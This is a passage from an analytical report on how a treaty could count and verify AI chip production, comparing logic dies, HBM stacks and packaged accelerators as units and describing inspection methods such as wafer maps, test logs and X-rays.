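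Academic models don't supply the missing defect densities. The June 2026 model by Du and colleagues gives none for processes newer than 28 nm, which is more than a decade old. It uses 0.03 to 0.05 defects per square centimetre for 28 nm and 0.08 to 0.15 for 45 nm. These ranges make the illustrative 0.1 plausible for a chip factory, but they are not evidence about TSMC's newest lines.

For SMIC, the Chinese fab that Huawei increasingly depends on, the evidence is more indirect. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The teardown found wiring 32.5 nm apart at its finest and a transistor density 38 percent below that of Intel's 18A process. These measurements show how finely SMIC can print, but not its yield, because a working chip holds no evidence of how many others on its wafer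 failed. Epoch AI reasonably infers from Huawei's smaller dies that yield was a concern, but gives no percentage. A negotiator could not responsibly base a conversion factor for SMIC on either source.

Any factor for converting wafers to good dies would go out of date. In the data that Tom's Hardware described, defect density dropped significantly on every process as production grew. TSMC attributes faster improvement to larger volumes and a wider variety of products, both of which help its engineers find faults sooner. If the parties agreed on a ratio of good dies to wafers during a process's first year, it would soon understate output.

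Makers guard yield data mainly because yield reveals what a chip costs. The silicon in one good die costs the price of the wafer divided by the number of good dies on it. Epoch AI estimates the price of a 5 nm wafer at about $17,500, so each good die costs about $650 if there are 27 on the wafer and about $440 if there are 40. A rival could use this cost to work out a designer's profit margin, and a customer could use it to bargain with a fab. SMIC's yield would also help US officials judge how well their export controls are working.

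A declaration of good dies would reveal some information about yield even if it never mentioned yield. If a state declared both its wafer starts and its good dies for each chip design, anyone with both figures could calculate the number of good dies per wafer. Companies would therefore have reason to resist this unit more strongly than a count of wafers.

### Chiplets and whole-wafer processors

In a plain count, a small die and a large one are equal, and the designer decides how large a die is. Many designers now split a processor into several smaller dies, called chiplets, and join them in one package. Suppose a company replaces an 800 mm² die with four chiplets of 200 mm² each. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre the wafer holds 293 chiplets, of which about 240 are good. That is enough for 60 processors, compared with 27 from a wafer of H100-sized dies. The number of processors has a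 little more than doubled, but the number of good dies has gone up ninefold. (Real chiplets need some extra area for the links between them.)

Under a limit on good dies, a company could make far fewer processors from chiplets than from large single dies. The limit would therefore give it an incentive to return to large dies and waste more silicon.

Chiplets also make it harder to convert a count of dies into a count of finished chips. *Chiplet Actuary* notes that engineers can't estimate the overall yield of a product with several dies by multiplying the yields of the stages, because the manufacturing flow is more complex. One package may need dies of different designs from different wafers, and a shortage of any one design delays assembly.

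The word "die" needs a definition too. Epoch AI describes a purported image of the Ascend 950PR in which two computing dies sit between what appear to be input-output dies, which move data on and off the chip. Nvidia's Rubin also has separate chiplets for input and output. Read literally, "die" would also cover the memory dies in an HBM stack and the interposer, which is usually made of silicon too. A treaty would presumably count only the logic dies that do the arithmetic.

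That definition may not last long, since chipmakers are starting to stack logic dies. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia will reportedly do so in its Feynman generation, expected in 2028, and Huawei plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030. If a fab bonds two wafers together before cutting them, each piece contains two layers of logic. The Department of Commerce faced the same problem when it had to add stacked wafers to the units in its guardrails rule.

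Wafer-scale processors cause the opposite problem. The American company Cerebras makes a single processor of about 46,000 mm² from each wafer. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, each processor would have about 46 defects, so the chance of a perfect one is practically zero. Cerebras can still sell it because the design includes spare cores and routes data around the faulty ones. A wafer therefore produces 240 good dies in the chiplet example, 27 at the size of an H100, or one at Cerebras.

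The parties could reduce these distortions by declaring the total area of good dies instead of their number. The three wafers would then count as 48,000 mm², 22,000 mm² and 46,000 mm², which is much closer to the amount of usable silicon on each. But a square millimetre from one fab can hold more circuitry than one from another. Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P process at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre and SMIC's most advanced process in mass production at 113 million.

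### Checking a die count

A fab's good dies, rejects and dies still waiting for a test must add up to its gross dies. If it finishes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, the total must be 60,000. Inspectors can count the dies on a wafer themselves, so the maker cannot easily dispute the total. They then need to check how the maker divided it among the three groups.

Inspectors could start with the wafer maps, comparing the map of a wafer they select with the wafer itself before it is cut into dies. Convincing maps are also hard to invent, because real defects cluster within a wafer and, as Bogdanov and colleagues emphasise, their density also varies from wafer to wafer and batch to batch. Maps with evenly scattered failures would not resemble those from any real fab. However, maps would not reveal that a fab had made its pass mark stricter, because the failures on them would be real test results.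 To detect that, inspectors need the test program and the underlying measurements, such as which blocks failed on each die.

Scrap records can confirm that the rejects existed and were destroyed. If the fab declares 40,000 good dies from its 1,000 wafers, it should have 20,000 rejects. An H100-sized die weighs about 1.5 grams at full wafer thickness, so the scrap should weigh around 29 kg, or less if the plant has ground the wafers thinner. Weighing cannot distinguish faulty dies from working ones or from other silicon, so the treaty would have to require plants to keep their rejects intact until inspectors had seen them.

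Inspectors could then retest a random sample. In the earlier example, a maker that insisted on 144 working blocks would have 33,000 rejects from 1,000 wafers, and about 13,000 of them would be usable. A sample of ten would include at least one usable die more than 99 percent of the time. Detecting smaller diversions takes larger samples. If only 1 reject in 100 worked, inspectors would have to test about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. The test also requires a probe card and software made for that die, which belong to the maker or the designer. To catch a rigged tester, inspectors could mix in a few dies they already know are good and see whether they pass.

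Stored dies are the hardest part of the count. Some stock is normal because testing and cutting wafers takes one to four weeks before packaging begins, according to Epoch AI's estimate. A fab that makes 40,000 good dies a month would therefore have roughly 9,000 to 37,000 of them on hand, and a much larger stock would need explaining. Dies also keep well enough for a company to stockpile them, as Huawei did with dies made by TSMC.

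Company accounts are little help in estimating a stock of bare dies. Nvidia's balance sheet for January 2026 lists $8.8 billion of unfinished goods but does not separate bare dies from chips already in packaging. Epoch AI has to assume the split. Its central estimate is that about 30 percent of the unfinished chips were still only logic dies, with a range of 18 to 45 percent.

A physical count would establish how many dies are in any storeroom that inspectors can enter. But a hundred thousand bare dies the size of an H100's contain only about 63 litres of silicon, and would fit in a small room even in protective trays. Inspectors are therefore unlikely to find a hidden stock by searching for it. They would have a better chance of detecting it by checking whether the good dies, rejects and untested dies add up to the number that left the fab.

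## Stacks of high-bandwidth memory

Most AI accelerators need several HBM stacks in the same package, so a state that hid logic dies could do little with them unless it could also get the memory. Since almost all HBM goes to AI chips, a treaty that counted stacks would have far less non-AI production to exclude than one that counted wafers. However, stacks differ in size and speed, and the number per accelerator varies.

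### How a stack is made

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers. Unlike ordinary DRAM, it has vertical copper wires, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), that carry power and data up through the stack of dies. Applied Materials, which sells chipmaking equipment, says in *HBM* that HBM requires around 19 steps on top of the roughly 700 for conventional DRAM.

All the main producers use a similar process, judging by *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) and an SK Hynix conference talk covered in ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The memory maker etches narrow holes into the wafer, fills them with copper and completes the wiring above them. It adds tiny solder bumps to the front, glues the wafer to a carrier for support, grinds the back until the copper shows, and adds bumps there too. It then cuts the wafer into dies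 and stacks 8 or 12 of them on a base die, which connects the stack to the processor.

SK Hynix joins the layers by melting the bumps of whole batches of stacks at once and then filling the gaps with a moulding compound. Samsung and Micron use heat and pressure to attach each layer separately, with a film in between. The maker then tests the complete stack, so that a faulty one does not spoil an expensive package.

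Every layer is another chance to fail. If each bond succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a stack of n memory dies on a base die has a yield of

Y = pⁿ.

If each layer succeeds 99 percent of the time, an 8-layer stack succeeds 92 percent of the time, a 12-layer stack 89 percent and a 16-layer stack 85 percent. Patel and colleagues use the same formula but give 87 percent for 12 layers, which appears to be a mistake. At 98 percent per layer, the yield falls to 78 percent for 12 layers and 72 percent for 16. Patel and colleagues warn that the formula is too simple, because a slight tilt that is harmless after a few layers can ruin a taller stack.

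Taller stacks also lower the stack count, mainly because each stack uses more dies and only slightly because of yield. Suppose a plant has 12,000 working memory dies of 3 GB each. At a yield of 99 percent per layer, it can make about 886 good 12-layer stacks holding 31,900 GB in total, or 639 good 16-layer stacks holding 30,700 GB. Choosing 16 layers gives 28 percent fewer stacks but only 4 percent less memory.

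According to Patel and colleagues, the industry now quotes HBM capacity as TSV capacity, the number of wafers a plant can fit with vertical wires, because an ordinary DRAM line mainly lacks the tools for that step. A state with a large DRAM industry could therefore expand its HBM output by buying those tools, without building a new fab. Each HBM wafer would hold less memory than an ordinary DRAM wafer because the wires take up space. SK Hynix's HBM3 dies store 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for one of its ordinary DRAM dies.

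### Stacks, gigabytes or bandwidth

A state could declare its memory output as the number of stacks, their total capacity in gigabytes, or their total bandwidth (the data they can deliver per second). These typical stacks from three generations show how much the choice matters.

| Stack | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2E, 8 layers | 16 GB | 460 GB/s |
| HBM3E, 12 layers | 36 GB | 1,024 GB/s |
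| HBM4, 12 layers | 36 GB | 2,048 GB/s |
| HBM4, 16 layers | 48 GB | 2,048 GB/s |

A limit of one million stacks would allow 16 million GB of memory if the stacks were the oldest kind, or 48 million GB with more than four times the bandwidth if they were the newest. Capacity also varies within a generation. According to Flaherty's *HBM4 standard doubles channel count for AI boost*, the HBM4 standard permits 4 to 16 layers of either 24 or 32 gigabits each, so a stack can hold from 12 GB to 64 GB.

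A limit in gigabytes would remove that problem but encourage designers to put less memory beside each processor. Huawei lists its Ascend 950DT with either 144 GB or 96 GB of memory, and with 4 TB/s of bandwidth in both versions. Epoch AI infers that both have four stacks, with 12 layers per stack in the larger version and 8 in the smaller. Under a fixed limit in gigabytes, Huawei could make 50 percent more accelerators by choosing the smaller version, each with the same logic dies as the larger one.

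Bandwidth is closer to what many users need, because AI processors often wait for data. A stack's bandwidth is the number of data connections times the speed of each, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. For HBM4, JEDEC, the industry's standards body, specifies 2,048 connections at up to 8 gigabits per second each, which gives up to 2,048 GB/s.

But the accelerator's designer chooses how fast the stacks run. AMD's MI455X runs its HBM4 at roughly 7.6 gigabits per second per connection, according to ServeTheHome, or about 1.9 TB/s per stack. Nvidia's current specification for Rubin works out to 2.4 TB/s per stack, about 24 percent more. Nvidia has also lowered its figure for the whole chip, from the 22 TB/s listed in Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* to 19.2 TB/s, with the same 288 GB. A memory maker could therefore declare only the rated maximum of the stacks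 it ships, not the bandwidth they will provide in use.

Gigabytes are probably the best of these units for a treaty, provided the state breaks the total down by generation and number of layers. Its partners could then work out the number of stacks and their rated bandwidth.

### Why Epoch AI uses dollars

Epoch AI measures the world's HBM supply in dollars, at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. It estimates each quarter's supply by dividing a supplier's HBM revenue by its share of the market. If a supplier sold $2 billion of HBM and had a fifth of the market, the whole market was worth $10 billion. To estimate how much HBM a chip designer used, Epoch AI multiplies the number of the designer's accelerators by the gigabytes of HBM in each and the price per gigabyte. It then divides by the packaging yield, to include stacks lost in failed packages.

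Dollars are a sensible unit for an outside analyst. Memory makers publish their revenue, though not all of them report HBM separately, and the analyst can add up dollar figures across several generations of memory.

Prices are a problem for a treaty because they change for reasons unrelated to output. Epoch AI uses $12 to $15 per gigabyte for HBM2E, so $1 billion could buy 67 million to 83 million GB. If a shortage raised the price by a third, a declaration in dollars would rise by a third even if no more memory was produced. Under a limit in dollars, the same shortage would reduce the amount of memory a state could make. A government that controlled both a memory maker and its customer could also set a low price to keep the declared value down.

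### Stacks per accelerator

To convert memory into accelerators, the parties need to know how much each model carries.

| Accelerator | HBM stacks | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |
| AMD MI455X | 12 | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8t | 6 | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8i | 8 | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 8 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
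| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 4 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | probably none | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |

AMD states that the MI455X has 12 stacks, while Nvidia gives a combined total of 12 Nvidia and HBM4 chips for each Rubin processor. Eight 36 GB stacks would account for Rubin's 288 GB and leave four Nvidia dies, which fits a design with two computing dies and separate input-output chiplets.

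The stack counts for Google's chips come from a company talk covered in ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), and the memory capacities come from Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. The capacity of 216 GB per TPU 8t is consistent with Google's statement that a system of 9,600 of these chips shares 2 petabytes of HBM, since 9,600 × 216 GB is 2.07 petabytes. The Huawei figures are based on Epoch AI's reading of company documents and its estimate that the 910C uses 16 GB stacks.

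Every accelerator in the table that uses HBM has 36 GB per stack, except the 910C and the smaller 950DT. For new chips today, counting stacks would therefore be nearly equivalent to counting gigabytes. That will change as makers adopt 16-layer stacks, which SK Hynix was still qualifying when it gave its talk.

Eight million stacks would be enough for 1 million Rubins, 1.33 million TPU 8t chips, 2 million Ascend 950DTs or 667,000 MI455Xs, before packaging losses. These chips differ greatly in how much computing they do with their memory. Rubin has the same number of stacks and gigabytes as the B300, but its peak speed on 4-bit numbers is about 2.6 times as high. Its memory bandwidth is 2.4 times as high, so a unit based on bandwidth would have tracked that improvement quite well.

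Google's TPU 8i would rank above its TPU 8t in any of the three memory units, although the 8i's peak 4-bit speed is a fifth lower. The 8i has about a third more memory and bandwidth. Google designed it for inference, the running of finished AI models, which needs more HBM per unit of computation than training does.

A treaty also can't assume a fixed number of stacks per accelerator for long. TSMC plans packages with room for 20 stacks in 2028 and 24 in 2029, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. Nvidia may use fewer stacks for a while. Early reports put its Rubin Ultra chip at 1 TB of memory, but Epoch AI describes newer reports that the company is exploring versions with as little as 192 GB because of the memory shortage.

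### When memory is a good guide to chip output

HBM output tracks accelerator output most closely when HBM is the scarcest input. Designers then use almost every stack they can buy, and more logic dies or packaging machines would not produce more accelerators. HBM became the main bottleneck during 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. While HBM is the bottleneck, a sharp rise in its output would be good evidence that accelerator output was about to rise too.

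The connection was weaker in late 2024 and early 2025, when packaging limited accelerator production more than HBM did. A treaty might weaken it again. If the parties agreed to make fewer accelerators, HBM would no longer be scarce, and memory makers could keep making stacks and stockpile them unless the treaty limited them too. A declaration of HBM would then overstate the number of accelerators being made, though it would still show how many a state could quickly build.

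### Accelerators without HBM

The more serious error is to miss accelerators entirely because they have no HBM. The main example is Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which makes up about half of the company's planned output for 2026. Epoch AI infers that the chip has no HBM partly from its low bandwidth and partly from a purported image of it, in which the memory sits too far from the computing dies to be HBM. The most likely alternative is LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that China's CXMT already makes in quantity. Epoch AI also considers a custom design between ordinary DRAM and HBM, and lawyers could argue over whether that counted as HBM.

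Slower memory is acceptable for prefill, the first of two stages in running a language model. In prefill, the processor reads the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. In decode, the second stage, it writes the answer a little at a time and has to fetch the model's data again at each step. Huawei aims the 950PR at prefill and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has the same computing die. Nvidia sells a similar chip, the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which uses graphics memory and matches the 950PR's bandwidth and peak speed on 4-bit numbers. A strict limit on HBM would give every designer a reason to make more chips of this kind.

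Other inference chips rely on memory built into the logic die. Hashrate Index lists about 500 MB for each Groq 3 LPU, an inference chip that Nvidia offers in racks alongside Rubin. The built-in memory is fast, at around 80 TB/s, but it would take 576 of these chips to match the memory capacity of a single Rubin. A large installation could therefore contain thousands of AI processors that would not be counted in an HBM declaration. A treaty that used HBM as its unit would need a separate count for accelerators without it.

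### Stored and recovered stacks

A stack may also enter an accelerator long after a memory maker has sold it. Some delay is normal. Epoch AI assumes that HBM goes into a package about eight weeks before the finished accelerator ships, so many stacks from November and December end up in accelerators that ship the next year. Designers also keep some stacks in reserve. Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and HBM made up roughly $0.8 billion to $2.1 billion of that under Epoch AI's assumptions. This is about one to two and a half weeks of world HBM supply at the late 2025 rate.

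Deliberate stockpiles can be much larger, as when Chinese firms bought roughly 13 million stacks before US export controls took effect. They also take up little space. A million HBM4 stacks, enough for 125,000 Rubins, contain about 109 litres of material. An opening inventory of stacks would therefore be as important as a declaration of new ones. Without that inventory, a state could keep making accelerators for a year or more after its declared HBM supply had stopped.

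Stacks can sometimes be removed from their packages and reused. Patel and colleagues described a trade in 2025 that got around the export controls by shipping HBM to China inside packages, from which buyers could unsolder the stacks. Inspectors would miss these stacks if they stopped counting every stack once it was packaged. A balance of stacks therefore needs an entry for those recovered from packages, including packages that failed their final test.

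### Checking a stack count

Inspectors would deal with only a handful of memory makers, but two of the three largest, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so a treaty between the United States and China alone would leave much of the world's HBM undeclared. Inspectors would also have to visit the plants that assemble the stacks, as well as the memory fabs. For example, XMC, a smaller Chinese producer, makes wafers for Huawei's HBM, and SJSemi assembles the stacks.

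The machines that bond the layers set a limit on output, which inspectors can calculate as

machines × dies per hour × available hours ÷ dies per stack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 machines each place 300 dies an hour for 511 hours a month. Together they can place 15.3 million dies a month, enough for about 1.28 million 12-layer stacks or 960,000 16-layer stacks before subtracting failures. The placement speed has to be observed because it depends on the bonding method and published accounts conflict. Patel and colleagues consider SK Hynix's batch method far more productive than bonding each layer separately, while ServeTheHome's notes on the SK Hynix talk describe the layer-by-layer method as highly productive.

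The suppliers of these machines have useful records too. The Korean company Hanmi supplied all of SK Hynix's bonders for HBM until late 2024. When Hanmi withdrew its service engineers during a dispute in April 2025, Patel and colleagues thought SK Hynix would, within months or even weeks, be unable to ship its main products. A supplier that a plant depends on so heavily should know how many machines the plant is running. But Hanwha, ASMPT and Besi are competing for the business, so inspectors would need records from several suppliers.

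Sales figures for bonding machines are weaker evidence. China's share of sales at Besi, which makes these machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But Besi's most advanced bonders can join logic dies as well as memory, and Epoch AI treats the figures as a noisy signal of Huawei's plans to stack logic. An inspector who took the increase as new HBM capacity could be badly wrong.

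Test logs come closest to a direct count of stacks, because the maker tests each stack before packaging. The logs should agree with the number of dies that went into assembly. If a plant used 12,000 memory dies for 12-layer stacks and has none still in process, its log should list 1,000 stacks, passed or failed. Inspectors could retest a sample of the failures, as with rejected dies.

Sales records show where the good stacks went. HBM has few large buyers, so inspectors could match the memory makers' invoices with deliveries at the packaging plants. The company that buys the HBM is often not the one that packages it. Amazon, for example, buys HBM directly instead of leaving the purchase to its design partners. The records therefore need to include each batch's location as well as its owner.

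Inspectors could X-ray finished accelerators to count the stacks in each package without destroying the chip, and a laboratory can open a few samples to learn more. TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Floorplan Analysis* (2025) identified 12 memory dies of 24 gigabits each on a base die, along with the process Samsung used to make them. (It gives the capacity as 32 GB, but twelve such dies hold 36 GB.) Yole Group sells a similar analysis of an SK Hynix stack, with cross-sections and a reconstruction of the manufacturing process. A teardown of Huawei's 910C traced its memory to Samsung or SK Hynix, so opening samples can also expose a state that declares foreign stacks as its own production.

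Inspectors using an X-ray could still overcount the stacks if they included every block beside the processor, because designers sometimes put blank silicon where a stack would go. To check the count, inspectors could power up the accelerator and measure how much memory it can use.

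## Packaged accelerators

The finished accelerator is the easiest of the five units to count individually. Manufacturers cut wafers into dies and enclose dies and HBM stacks in packages, but an accelerator stays whole from the packaging plant to the data centre. Sellers and buyers already count accelerators for invoices and warranties, and an inspector can check the same one at the factory and again years later in a server.

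A treaty could count packaged accelerators, or it could measure packaging plants' capacity in CoWoS wafers per month. Wafers per month would be a poor treaty unit because the number of accelerators per wafer keeps changing and some accelerators aren't packaged with CoWoS.

### From interposer wafer to accelerator

CoWoS stands for chip on wafer on substrate, which is also the order of assembly. The plant starts with a 300 mm wafer of interposers. CoWoS capacity figures are counts of these wafers. The plant attaches tested logic dies and HBM stacks to each interposer with tiny solder bumps, fills the gaps and covers the chips with a moulding compound. It then saws the wafer into pieces, each with one interposer and its chips.

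Next, the plant solders each piece to a substrate, a stiff board of plastic and copper that spreads the interposer's fine wiring out to contacts large enough for a circuit board. The plant then adds a lid or frame and runs the final test.

Epoch AI estimates the number of packages per wafer from the size of the interposer. It lays out the logic dies and the 11 mm square HBM stacks, calculates the size of the interposer beneath them, and then calculates how many interposers fit on a wafer after subtracting the unusable edge. The same method, with a millimetre or two added for gaps, gives rough figures for two Nvidia chips.

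The H100's logic die is about 26 mm wide and 31 mm long. Five HBM stacks and one dummy block, each about 11 mm wide, sit beside it, three on each side. The interposer must therefore be about 11 + 26 + 11 = 48 mm wide and 33 mm long, or 50 × 34 mm with gaps. The interposers have to line up on the wafer because saw cuts are straight. The best grid on the usable 294 mm circle has eight rows of 1, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 and 1, which makes 28 packages.

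Rubin is much larger, because each of its two computing dies is about the maximum printable size, according to SemiAnalysis. If the two dies lie end to end with four of the eight HBM stacks along each side, the interposer is about 57 mm wide. If the input-output chiplets add 5 mm at each end (an assumption), it is about 64 mm long. A wafer then holds 12 packages, in rows of 2, 4, 4 and 2. Another 4 mm of length would reduce that to 11. (The formula for gross dies is too rough for rectangles this large. It would give 7.)

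If TSMC used 130,000 wafers a month entirely for one chip, it could therefore start about 3.6 million H100s or 1.6 million Rubins.

Packages will keep getting larger. TSMC (2026) now makes packages of 5.5 reticles, where one reticle is about 850 mm², the maximum size of a single die. The package it plans for 2028 will measure 14 reticles and hold about 10 large computing dies and 20 memory stacks. It will be roughly 100 × 120 mm, so only two would fit on a wafer in a straight grid, or three if the plant staggered them.

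The number of CoWoS wafers tracks the amount of computing silicon better than the number of packages does, because a wafer carries a similar number of computing dies for each design: 28 when used for H100s, 24 for Rubins and 20 to 30 for the 2028 package. This advantage lasts only while everyone packages chips on wafers of this kind.

### Capacity and yield

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity in wafers, so the available figures come from suppliers, investors and the trade press. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports 130,000 by the end of that year and a plan for 260,000 by 2028.

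*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes the figure in its title to "market chatter". *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (Eastmoney, 2026), a repost of Chinese-language coverage from the same trade paper, describes 200,000 as the low end and says optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027.

| Date | CoWoS wafers per month at TSMC | Basis |
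|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Trade reports used by Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Trade reports used by Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Trade reports used by Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | about 130,000 | Supply-chain reports |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | Supply-chain reports |

Forecasts for the end of 2026 have risen quickly. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publisher, expected 88,000 wafers a month, about a third below the current figure. According to Eastmoney, TSMC itself planned for 110,000. If a treaty took its baseline from outside estimates, that baseline could be badly wrong within a year or so.

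TSMC's public statements describe growth in its CoWoS capacity. According to TrendForce, TSMC forecasts that this capacity will grow by an average of more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports that Jun He, the vice president in charge of advanced packaging, said in August 2026 that TSMC had nearly doubled the capacity in each of the past three years and now ran 10 advanced packaging facilities. These statements are consistent with the supply-chain figures, but they can't be converted into wafers without a starting value.

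That capacity may not be fully used either. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US designers used 98 or 99 percent of it around the start of 2025, but only 83 to 86 percent in the later quarters of that year. Other customers may have used the rest, or some of it may have been idle. But in July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

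The company has been more open about yield. In May 2026, vice president Yuan Li-pen put the yield of 5.5-reticle packages at over 98 percent (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). In August, He said that yields were consistently above 98 percent across several customers' AI products and as high as 99 percent in some cases. Both figures come from the company, and neither report specifies whether a package that fails because of a faulty die counts against the yield.

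Packaging yield adds little uncertainty to a count of accelerators, far less than die yield does. If TSMC used 130,000 wafers to package Rubins with a 98 percent yield, about 1.53 million of the 1.56 million packaged would work.

### Panels and other firms' processes

Cutting large rectangles from a round wafer wastes much of it. TSMC is therefore developing CoPoS (chip on panel on substrate), which replaces the wafers with square panels. TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* (2026) gives a panel size of 310 × 310 mm, with pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028. DIGITIMES's *TGV still faces technical barriers; CoPoS commercialization not likely until 2030* (2026) gives 2030 as the earliest likely date for commercialization.

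A panel of that size has 1.36 times the area of a wafer, but the ratio of packages per panel to packages per wafer is not fixed. The following counts assume a straight grid and a 3 mm edge loss for both shapes.

| Package | Interposer | Per wafer | Per 310 mm panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 50 × 34 mm | 28 | 48 |
| Rubin | 57 × 64 mm | 12 | 20 |
| Planned 14-reticle package | 100 × 120 mm | 2 | 6 |

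A panel thus equals 1.7 wafers for the two existing chips and three for the planned one. Under a limit on CoWoS wafers, if a state moved its packaging from wafers to panels, its declared figure would fall to zero while its output stayed the same. A limit on wafers and panels together would need a conversion rate between them, and that rate depends on the product.

"Panels per month" would be no better, because panels vary in size. Taiwanese display makers already package power and radio chips on panels as large as 620 × 750 mm, almost five times the area of TSMC's. *TSMC's 310mm push threatens Samsung's PLP lead* (Wang, 2026) describes competition over which format equipment makers and packaging firms will adopt.

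TSMC expects to keep its wafer-based packaging technology for the largest processors and to fit as many as 58 large dies in one package (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon*). A treaty would have to deal with both wafers and panels for years.

Customers can also have another firm package their dies. TrendForce expects outside packaging firms to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of similar capacity, which a declaration of TSMC's CoWoS wafers would leave out. DIGITIMES counts "CoWoS and CoWoS-like" capacity together, and forecast 1.3 million wafers for 2026. Analysts can use this category, but treaty lawyers would want it to specify how similar to CoWoS a process must be to count.

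Intel's EMIB process connects neighbouring chips through small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate under their edges. It needs no interposer wafer, so an accelerator built this way would add nothing to a count of those wafers. TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025) reported that some cloud companies were considering EMIB for their own chips because they needed larger packages. TSMC's Wei said in July that he welcomed the alternative, since TSMC would still sell the wafers for the logic dies.

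A count of finished packages avoids all these conversions. It also includes accelerators with ordinary memory, many of which need no interposer and would be missing from both CoWoS and HBM figures.

### What counts as one accelerator

Nvidia has changed its way of counting twice. Its Blackwell rack, the NVL72, is named for its 72 packages. In March 2025 the company announced the next rack as the Vera Rubin NVL144. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* describes chief executive Jensen Huang apologising on stage and explaining that Nvidia would now count dies. The new rack also had 72 packages with two computing dies each, so the number in the name had doubled although the number of packages had not changed.

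Nvidia later dropped that idea. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that the company went back to counting packages, as it had for Blackwell. Nvidia's product page now uses the name Vera Rubin NVL72. The page lists 12 petabytes of HBM for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or about 300 GB each. That is close to the 288 GB in one package, so "GPU" means a package there too.

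The total for one rack can vary widely depending on how an accelerator is defined. The table's board count is based on HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA's Vera Rubin AI Superchip*, which describes a board with two Rubin GPUs and one CPU.

| Item counted | Number in one Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|
| Racks | 1 |
| Boards | 36 |
| Rubin packages | 72 |
| Computing dies | 144 |
| Rubin dies, with input-output chiplets | 288 |
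| HBM stacks | 576 |

"Chip" would be a poor unit for a treaty because the count depends on which parts are included. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) describes a 40-rack system with 1,152 Rubin GPUs but nearly 20,000 Nvidia dies, because it also contains ordinary processors, network chips and other parts.

Boards and modules are unsuitable units because a maker can change how many packages each one holds. Nvidia puts two Rubin packages on the board in its large rack, while another of its products connects eight for use in ordinary servers. If the treaty counted boards, a company could halve its declared output by putting four packages on a board instead of two. A server factory in another country may also assemble the boards, long after the packages have left the state where they were made.

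The package is the better choice because packages are hard to divide or combine after they leave the plant. The CHIPS Act rule also uses packages per year as the unit for packaging plants, though it does not separate accelerators from other products. A treaty could define an accelerator as one package with at least one logic die designed mainly for AI arithmetic.

That definition would still reward larger packages. The 14-reticle package planned for 2028 would have about five times as many computing dies as a Rubin but would count the same. According to TrendForce, TSMC plans a wafer-sized system for 2029 that combines up to 16 CoWoS modules and 64 HBM stacks. Lawyers could argue about whether it is one accelerator or 16. States should therefore declare the model of each package and the numbers of computing dies and HBM stacks inside it, so that merging several packages into one would show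 up in the declaration.

### What a bare count misses

The biggest problem with counting packages is that a slow accelerator counts as much as a fast one, which is the reason to measure performance as well. The plant's own bookkeeping causes smaller problems.

Suppose a plant assembles 10,000 Rubins and 9,700 pass the final test. It repairs 200 of the 300 failures, perhaps by redoing a faulty solder joint, and 150 of those pass on the second attempt. A state could honestly declare 10,000 accelerators assembled, 10,200 tests run, 9,700 accelerators passed first time or 9,850 ready to ship. The treaty should specify that each package counts once, on the day it first passes the final test.

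Returns cause a similar problem. If a customer sends back 500 faulty accelerators and the plant repairs them and ships them again, they leave the plant twice without adding to production. If the plant sends replacements instead, those are new production, and the declaration has to show what happened to the returned ones.

The treaty also needs a rule for rejected packages. A package with one bad HBM stack may still compute, and its maker might sell it as a model with less memory or use it in its own data centre. As with dies, the simplest rule is to count every package that the plant does not destroy.

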